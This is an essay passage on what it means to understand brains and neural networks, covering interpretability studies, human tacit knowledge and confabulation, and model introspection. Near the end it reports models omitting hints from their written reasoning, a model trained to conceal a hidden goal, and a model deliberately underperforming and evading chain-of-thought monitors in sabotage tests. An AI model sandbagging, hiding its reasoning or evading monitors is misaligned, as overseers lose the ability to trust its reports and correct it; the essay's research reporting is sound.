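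Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation. The five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each possible answer to each sum. Of the network's 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula that used only one value of k, and replacing their outputs with the formula's left the network's accuracy unchanged. When the researchers removed the parts of the scores that belonged to the five values of k, performance fell to chance. When they kept only those parts, the error fell by 70%, so the parts covered by the explanation were more accurate than the network's full scores.

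Premise 3 is false for this network. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can understand why it gives a particular answer, and can check the explanation against every sum it can be given. But the network only does addition, and Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing it took a great deal of manual effort.

They could also use the explanation to see what had happened during training. The circles behind the sudden improvement on unseen sums had developed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training sums, while performance on unseen sums was still poor. The improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. More recently, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) combined experiments with mathematical analysis to explain how such circles arise from random starting weights in two-layer networks. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket"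 mechanism, in which training favours the parts of a network that happened to start in a good position.

### The same task, a different procedure

Not every network trained on modular addition works this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Some used the procedure above, which the researchers call the Clock. Networks with their attention fixed, so that it did not depend on the input, tended to use a different procedure, the Pizza.

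A Pizza network also puts the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. The direction of this midpoint narrows down the answer, much as a slice of pizza covers one range of directions from the centre. The score has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, it is 0.97 for 8 + 7 and 0.71 for 9 + 6, although both sums equal 3. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. For both 10 + 4 and 11 + 5, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, but the answers should be 2 and 4, so that circle alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

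Pizza networks get round this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they left it three. The complete network and the Clock network both got every sum right, so someone who looked only at the answers could not have told them apart. The difference was visible in the scores. For individual circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

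Zhong and colleagues could also partly explain why a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. The Clock must multiply the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily produce. When the researchers gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly definite point. However, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task, and about 6–12% of the deeper ones, arranged numbers in circles. The researchers left the other procedures for later study.

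An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another, as it was for the collision-detecting networks that learned two opposite solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract procedure underlies the different solutions networks learn for modular addition, but this leaves open whether a network has only one correct explanation. In practice, researchers have to examine the network whose output they want to explain.

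### Tracing an answer in a language model

A language model is far larger than these networks and does far more. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model, released in October 2024. They drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from a particular input to a particular output. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method, which works roughly as follows.

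1. Researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's ordinary layers of units do. Its own units, called features, number up to 30 million, but training penalises it for using many of them at once. Only about a hundred are active for each word or piece of a word.
2. They work out what a feature represents by looking at passages of text that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, they label it "Texas".
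3. They run a prompt through the model and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. A contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to an Austin feature has a weight of 0.3, for instance, it contributes 0.6.
4. They remove features and connections that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

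The features form a dictionary that researchers can use to translate the model's activations into concepts. Each feature usually stands for one thing, so researchers can interpret the activations despite superposition.

In the simplest example, researchers ask Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to activate others that make the model output "Austin".

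This graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by changing Haiku's own activations.

| What the researchers did | What changed |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, and Haiku named other state capitals |
| Suppressed the "capital" features | The features that prompt the name of a capital weakened, but the Texas features barely changed |
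| Suppressed the features that prompt the name of a capital | Haiku's answer was no longer a capital |
| Replaced the Texas features with California features | Haiku answered "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers took the California features from a similar question about Oakland. Replacing one state's features with another's and getting the second state's capital is better evidence than suppression alone, because it also shows what information the features carry. Silencing part of a mouse's midbrain shows only that the mouse needs it to escape. Researchers have not done a comparable experiment on a fielder, which would require replacing his brain's estimate of one ball's flight with its estimate of another's and watching him run to a different place.

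The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path is only part of the explanation. Haiku appears to use the two-step reasoning and the shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths working in parallel for almost every prompt they investigated.

Another of their examples bears on Gyges's complaint that nobody knows how a chatbot's numbers produce a poem. Haiku had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it", and ended it with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Haiku began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So they could partly explain how the line came about and support the explanation with an experiment. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems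 they examined, and the explanation covers only the choice of rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own impression, since they had no agreed test of what counts as insight. They also chose the prompts, so it doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of everything Haiku does. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

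### What attribution graphs leave out

The dictionary of features is an imperfect copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the two match on a smaller, 18-layer language model. When they replaced the model's ordinary layers with their best dictionary, the most likely next word stayed the same in 50% of cases. They used only prompts that the model had got right without high confidence, so the test left out easy predictions.

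To study a single prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the dictionary doesn't fully reproduce the network's activity. The output then matches the network's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and much of the rest started from error terms. In a worse case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was error, and the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

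A substitute model that matches the original's output does not necessarily match its mechanism either. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, scoring about 0.8 on a measure where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the differences grew from layer to layer. Still, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of switching off the earlier feature.

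The dictionary can also simplify the order of events. For a question that linked Copenhagen with Denmark, a version with a separate dictionary for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, while the version used for Haiku showed only a short path. The short path is easier to follow, but it is the wrong explanation if the features really do strengthen each other over several layers in the model.

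The method's biggest omission may be attention. The graphs include the information that attention moves between words, but not why it moves that information. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended, and 1945 is option B. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active after the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found other features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they matter, but much of the explanation of how those features work is conjecture. According to Gao and colleagues, later work has made progress on explaining attention, although the results are usually still complicated.

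These gaps matter most to people who want to use graphs to check whether a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method and found no sign of a problem, this would be only weak evidence that there wasn't one, since they might easily have missed one.

Some of the limits are a matter of time and tools. A trained person can often spot the main steps in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs for models with public weights, so that outside researchers can use the method and look for its mistakes. Other limits are more basic, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) reviewed what remains unsolved in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. More than 25 researchers wrote the review,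 including Nanda and Lindsey, so people who have produced some of the best explanations agree that the problems are still open.

### Networks designed to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read instead of translating a finished one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many units.

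They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that were equally good at predicting code. When they instead froze only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

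One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer contains one unit that detects an opening mark of either kind and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

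Another circuit determines whether a list should close with one square bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The network detects opening brackets, averages this signal over everything it has read so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15 and that each opening bracket counts as 1. After ten symbols, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, which is below the threshold, while a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, which is above it. But after 40 symbols the nested list's average is only 0.05, so we would expect the network to close it with one bracket instead of two.

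Gao and colleagues tried this, and the network did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers could also make the network close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before it. The explanation allowed them to predict mistakes that they might not have found by testing the network on typical code. Psychologists similarly used the law of optical acceleration to predict where a fielder would run when they altered the flight of a virtual ball, but Gao and colleagues could also point to the parts of the network responsible.

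Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. They also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one and translated changes from one to the other, with preliminary results. In one test, changing the sparse network's record of a quotation mark made the ordinary network much more likely to close the quotation with the wrong mark.

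### The position in 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this approach to single weights. It tested the sparse code-writing network, two networks trained on simple stories (one sparse and one ordinary), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in the sparse networks, but not in the ordinary ones. Yosinski's idea is that understanding a network requires some understanding of all its weights, and this is therefore becoming realistic for networks that engineers design to be understood. In an ordinary network, the same weight can do different things in many circuits, so it may have no single meaning.

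Researchers hope that AI systems can do much of the work of explaining networks. Gao and colleagues expect that explaining complex behaviour would produce enormous circuits even in sparse networks, and that people might need automated help to understand them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a system that writes explanations of features and a separate 2026 paper on the pitfalls of evaluating such systems. Researchers would still have to check that the automated explanations were true.

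Premise 3 is therefore too strong, but it is close to true for most of what a large language model produces. Researchers can explain almost completely how a small network does sums. They can also identify some of the steps behind selected answers from a commercial language model, and confirm them by intervening in the model. For most prompts, nobody can yet give an account that is both short enough to follow and complete enough to rely on. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would not be enough.

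Premise 4, that the same kind of explanation is missing for brains and networks, remains doubtful, because researchers usually have a record of a language model's parts but do not know the procedure it follows. Experience with networks also suggests that a complete recording of the fielder's brain would not by itself explain his catch.

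## Can people or networks report how they did it?

Most people can't inspect the inside of a network as an engineer can, so if they want to know how a chatbot reached an answer, they ask it, just as they would ask a fielder about a catch. Premise 1 of the double-standard argument is that the fielder can't tell them. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) reports three experiments that tested this premise.

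### What catchers know about catching

In the first experiment, 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games imagined catching a ball thrown from 20 metres away and explained how they would know whether to stay still, run forward or run back. Only one mentioned the angle of his gaze, which the optical control law uses. He was a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, and he was wrong about how a catcher uses the angle.

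Some of the others credited "experience" but could not describe what they had learned from it. The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, and thought they were in the right place if the ball peaked halfway between them and the thrower. But fielders start running in the right direction before the ball peaks, and nothing in their view of an approaching ball shows them when it peaks. Air resistance also makes the path lopsided, so the peak would be a poor guide even if they could see it.

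In the second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change as they watched five different throws. The hardest was a ball caught in front of the eyes. The correct answer is that the gaze keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the ball arrives. In the earlier example, the ball stays up for 4 seconds and the fielder stands at the landing point. His gaze is at 27° after 1 second, 45° after 2 and 56° after 3, and it approaches 63° at the catch. The ball peaks after 2 seconds, so his gaze rises another 18° while the ball is falling.

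Most of the students thought their gaze would go up and then down. Their accuracy was 28% for this throw, compared with 98% for the easiest of the five, yet they were about equally confident about all five. The better players were no more accurate. Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from a false theory. Someone who pictures the throw from the side and assumes that his gaze rises and falls with the ball will be right about a ball that lands in front of him but wrong about one he catches at eye level.

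The third experiment tested people under conditions that favored accurate reports. Nine students caught real balls while concentrating on their gaze, and immediately after each throw they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. A camera recorded the ball and their eye position. On the catch closest to eye level, every student's gaze had risen throughout. One student chose the correct description, six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

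The six who answered "up and then constant" were not far wrong, since the gaze rises very slowly by the end. Reed and colleagues reply that people running for a ball control this slow rise at even steeper angles, so their visual systems must detect it. That is a good reason to think the brain has the information, but it does not make the six students' answer a serious mistake. The two students who reported a drop are stronger evidence that people can misreport how they do something.

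The experiments also assume that catchers use the angle of gaze. In 2010 optical acceleration cancellation was the only developed account of how people catch a ball that comes straight at them, but it now has a rival, the predictive model of Aguado and López-Moliner. Both accounts rely on how fast the gaze is rising, so whichever is correct, the students would be wrong about something their brains use.

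Reed and colleagues think the rule for catching is stored in the strengths of neural connections, and they describe an artificial network that learned it. The network received the changing angle of gaze and produced an acceleration forward or backward. A program kept the versions that got closest to the ball, mixed their structures to make new versions, and repeated this about 50 times. The final network ran so that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, as people's does, although nobody had given it that rule. A spoken report needs concepts such as "angle" and "rate", and connection strengths are not in that form. On this view, catchers cannot state their rule for much the same reason that a network cannot report its weights.

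### Knowing how and tacit knowledge

Philosophers had described this kind of ignorance long before. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued that skill cannot always depend on consulting a rule first. Consulting a rule is something people do well or badly, so doing it well would require consulting another rule, and so on forever.

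Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called what skilled people cannot put into words tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). One of his examples was the cyclist, who keeps his balance by steering towards the side on which he is falling. For a given tilt, the curve he needs depends on the square of his speed:

radius of curve = speed² ÷ (g × tan(tilt))

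To stay upright at a tilt of 5°, a cyclist needs to ride a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 m/s and about 117 metres at 10 m/s. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula that gives these radii, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

People learn to type much later in life, on a keyboard with the letters printed on the keys. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010) asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one key to another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or type the letters first. They were also worse at placing one key relative to another. In Snyder and colleagues (2014), typists who averaged 72 words per minute could correctly place only about 15 letters on a blank keyboard.

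Experts often know a lot of facts about their skill, but these may not describe what they did on a particular occasion. Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, discusses an experiment in which golfers listed the steps of a typical putt and then the steps of a putt they had just made. Experts wrote longer lists than novices for the typical putt, but the shortest lists of all for the putt they had just made. Cricket coaches teach batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and expert batters seem to believe that they do, but eye-tracking shows their eyes jumping ahead to where they expect it to bounce.

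Some philosophers argue that skill does involve knowing facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* addresses the hardest case for this view, H.M., a patient with severe amnesia who got better at tracing a star in a mirror without remembering that he had practised. Bermúdez takes a position in between, arguing that thinking about the components of a movement can ruin it, but that experts must keep their attention on the action as a whole. A fielder can therefore report what he was trying to do, even if he is wrong about what his eyes were doing. Premise 1 is true of the procedure behind the catch but not of the reason for it.

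### Wrong reasons for choices

People can be wrong about their reasons too, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

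Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a general theory about why people choose things, such as that shoppers pick stockings for their quality. As evidence, they noted that people who only heard about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as those who took part. The catchers seem to have done something similar when they explained their running with a theory about the ball's highest point.

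Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a more dramatic case, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in 13% of these trials. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Many gave reasons that could not have been true. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

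This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something. The experimenter had given these participants false evidence about what they chose, so the result doesn't show that people also confabulate when nobody is deceiving them. But Johansson, Hall and colleagues also compared the explanations of switched and genuine choices and found them similarly detailed, emotional and certain, so a listener would have had trouble telling which were made up.

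Later critics argued that people often report correctly. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) reinterpreted the stocking study. If a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and prefers the latest one as long as it seems no worse than the others, she will tend to choose the last pair. Position then affects her choice only through the order in which she looks, so she is not clearly wrong to deny that position was her reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people can report accurately on what they are currently attending to, especially if they think aloud while solving a problem, but become unreliable when asked afterwards about causes they never attended to.

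How people are questioned also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice blindness experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall, step by step, how they had decided. With this help, they detected the switch 80% of the time. People may therefore have more access to their decisions than their answers to a quick "why?" suggest, although few employers or banks question people this carefully.

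### How a model said it added 36 and 59

Language models give explanations as fluently as people do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal activity. They asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They used attribution graphs to find the steps that led to the answer.

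At school, people learn to add the last digits first. Six and nine make 15, so one writes 5 and carries the 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9. The researchers found no sign that Claude had done this. Its activity followed two main paths at the same time:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum without working out its exact value.
2. Another worked out the last digit exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5.

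Later steps combined the results. Suppose the estimate puts the sum from 88 to 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer must be 95, and no carrying is needed. The estimate can be quite rough, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with the right last digit.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, the mistake has the same origin as many human ones, because Claude's explanation came from a familiar theory of how people do arithmetic rather than from the computation that produced the answer.

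Attribution graphs capture only part of a model's activity, so they can't prove that no carrying took place elsewhere. Models also may not all add in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles and climbs as the numbers get larger. They propose that these models add with a version of the Clock procedure found in small networks. That would be a third way to add, and it doesn't involve carrying either.

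### What a model can put into words

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether models can report any of their internal activity. Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It usually failed, but it succeeded more often than chance would explain, given the number of possible concepts.

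*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to look for the activity that such reports depend on, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. They use gradients to calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's final activations, both for the current word and for later ones.
2. They average the result over 1,000 texts. This removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves each pattern's general tendency to make the model produce certain words.
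3. For any new text, they use this average to turn the activations at that layer into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them.

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these word patterns can account for. It makes up at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on it. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high among these patterns before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

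The lens picks out patterns by their effect on words, so those patterns should have some influence on reports. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found each concept's pattern by a separate method and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part contained only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part. When they repeated the injected-thought test, the model named the concept in most trials. They had already told the model in the prompt that someone might have implanted a thought, so this is better evidence that a model can name such a concept than that it would notice one without being asked.

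Another of their experiments resembles the one on catchers. They gave Sonnet a passage broken into lines of similar length. To continue it in the same format, the model has to keep track of how many characters are in a line.

| Task | Was the count in the J-space? | Effect of changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | No | The line still broke in the same place |
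| Say how long a line is | Yes | The answer changed from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at even more points in the text | The answer changed from F to S |

The answers in the table come from one passage, but the pattern held across eleven. When Sonnet simply continues the text, it uses the count without having it in a form it can report, just as a catcher uses his gaze. If a question requires the count, the model can bring it into the J-space and nearly always answers correctly. Most catchers, by contrast, chose the wrong description of their gaze even when the researchers had told them to attend to it.

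The steps of a longer calculation can also be reportable even when how each step was done is not. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. The lens did not show how the model added 4 and 17. People doing the sum in their heads could probably report the same three numbers, but would struggle to say how they knew that 4 and 17 make 21.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many other processes can use and people can talk about. The paper also notes that signals in the brain's workspace circulate for some time, while the model's activity passes through the layers once for each word. Another difference it lists is that human thoughts can be images or sounds, whereas the J-space consists almost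 entirely of words. Anthropic says none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

The lens finds only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, so it may miss many others. Swapping small numbers in some tasks often failed, perhaps because the model stores them in a form that the lens can't detect. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

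### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can help produce the answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. It is somewhat like a person's working on paper, but it can also be misleading.

Anthropic found that Claude's account of its reasoning was sometimes accurate and sometimes not. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and its internal activity showed that it had used this step. But when a problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation although the researchers found no evidence of one. In another version, the user said that he had worked out the problem and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked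 backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new one. Suggesting an answer to the square root problem did not change Claude's answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this kind of omission happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the models usually gave other reasons and left out what had changed their choice.

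A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. On harder problems, it may need its written reasoning to reach the answer, so it is less able to leave out the important steps. Developers have relied on this to check the written reasoning for misconduct, such as planning to cheat on a test. A 2025 paper with co-authors from OpenAI called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

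The technique has since become less dependable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misconduct from the written reasoning, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

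OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

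### Mistakes and concealment

People sometimes hide their reasons and sometimes mistake them, so a false report isn't always a confabulation. The catchers who misreported their gaze had no motive to mislead anyone. Claude's story about carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of error, although it is unclear whether it means anything to call a model sincere. When Astra fails an evaluation on purpose, that is closer to a lie.

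Training can teach a model to conceal things. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and penalised it for mentioning that goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it in the model's activity. Training what a model reports can also improve how it behaves. Anthropic trained another model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and the model then behaved dishonestly less often in tests without interruptions. Upbringing and work also shape what people admit to, but no employer can adjust a person's answers as precisely as training can adjust a model's.

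Researchers can check a model's report more thoroughly than a person's, because they can change the model's internal state and see whether the report changes too, as it did in the experiment with sports. Johansson and Hall could change only the photograph in the participant's hand, and most participants gave reasons for choosing the new photograph as if they had chosen it.

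## What would it take for a brain or a network to count as understood?

Whether a brain or a network counts as understood depends on the test. The five main candidates are predicting what the system will do in new cases, describing it briefly, predicting what will happen when someone changes it, connecting Marr's three levels, and building something that does the same job. Psychologists can predict which way a fielder will run while knowing almost nothing about his neurons, and engineers can read every number in a language model and still not know how it reached most of its answers.

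An explicit test is necessary because feeling that we understand something is a poor guide to whether we do. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She adds that stories are easy to find in a complicated system, since different methods of analysing the same recordings can suggest different ones.

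### A chip that engineers already understand

We can test whether a method leads to understanding by trying it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already removed the chip's casing, photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect to one another. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and recorded every transistor during the first ten seconds of each.

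Engineers explain the chip by describing how it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the part that can carry it out, and stores the result. If the instruction is to add two numbers, that part is an adder, made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. To add two binary digits, the adder produces a result digit and a digit to carry. For 1 + 1, which is 10 in binary, the result digit is 0 and the carried digit is 1. Most computer science students learn this explanation.

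Standard methods from neuroscience came nowhere near this explanation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | None of them is specialised for a game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain levels of brightness | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
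| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are side effects and reveal little about the flow of information |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several real influences, such as that of the decoder on the chip's status signals | Other influences between regions |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

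The experiment with disabled transistors is the most instructive because it used intervention. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Around 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference to any of them. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is part of something like an adder, which Donkey Kong happens to use in a way that the other two games do not. A researcher who found that the game cannot start without this transistor might wrongly conclude that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

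Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip and a complete recording of its activity, and they could change anything they liked. The study is therefore strong evidence that data and access are not enough, though it is weaker evidence against neuroscience as a whole. They accept that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, since starting a video game involves many at once. They also say that anyone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them. The research on escape in mice had both advantages, because it concentrated on one behaviour and started from the idea of a threshold.

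### Predicting new cases

The best argument for using prediction as a test of understanding is that predictions can be publicly shown to be wrong. Anyone can invent an explanation that fits existing results, and Craver's warning suggests that they will find it satisfying. An explanation that correctly predicts results nobody has seen yet has at least passed a test it could have failed.

However, one can predict a system perfectly without understanding it. Anyone who can add on a clock with 113 numbers can predict all 12,769 answers of the network that learned to do so, without knowing about the circles it uses. A second copy of a chatbot will also predict every word the first one writes, provided that neither chooses words at random, but having both copies doesn't teach their owner how the chatbot works.

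The choice of new cases also matters. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with x-values between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range about as well as the sine formula does, but it predicted poorly for x-values from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15.

The network had learned to fill the gaps between its examples, which is called interpolation, and it produced a sine wave because the examples followed one. Someone who had tested it only between −5 and 5 would probably have concluded that it had learned the formula for a sine curve. That explanation would have predicted the network's successes but not its failures, and an explanation should predict both. Gao and colleagues met this standard when they predicted from a circuit in their network that it would close long nested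 lists with too few brackets.

An explanation does not have to predict everything. Hasson and colleagues point out that the theory of evolution cannot predict what life on Earth will look like in a million years, yet few people conclude that biologists do not understand evolution.

### How short must an explanation be?

Members of an online forum once argued about a picture that looked like random noise to people but that a neural network classified as a baseball. Such a picture is easy to make. A program starts with noise, tries making each pixel slightly brighter or slightly dimmer, and keeps whichever change raises the network's score for "baseball". If the picture has 50,000 pixels and each change adds 0.0002 to the score, the changes together add 10, although each is too small for a person to notice.

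One member argued that this already explains the network's decision, because every pixel counts very slightly towards "baseball" and these small contributions add up. Another objected that such an explanation is as complicated as the procedure that classified the picture. It would also have to change completely if someone altered the colours a little. A person can look at baseballs of different sizes in different lights and give much the same reason each time, that the object is round and white with curved stitching.

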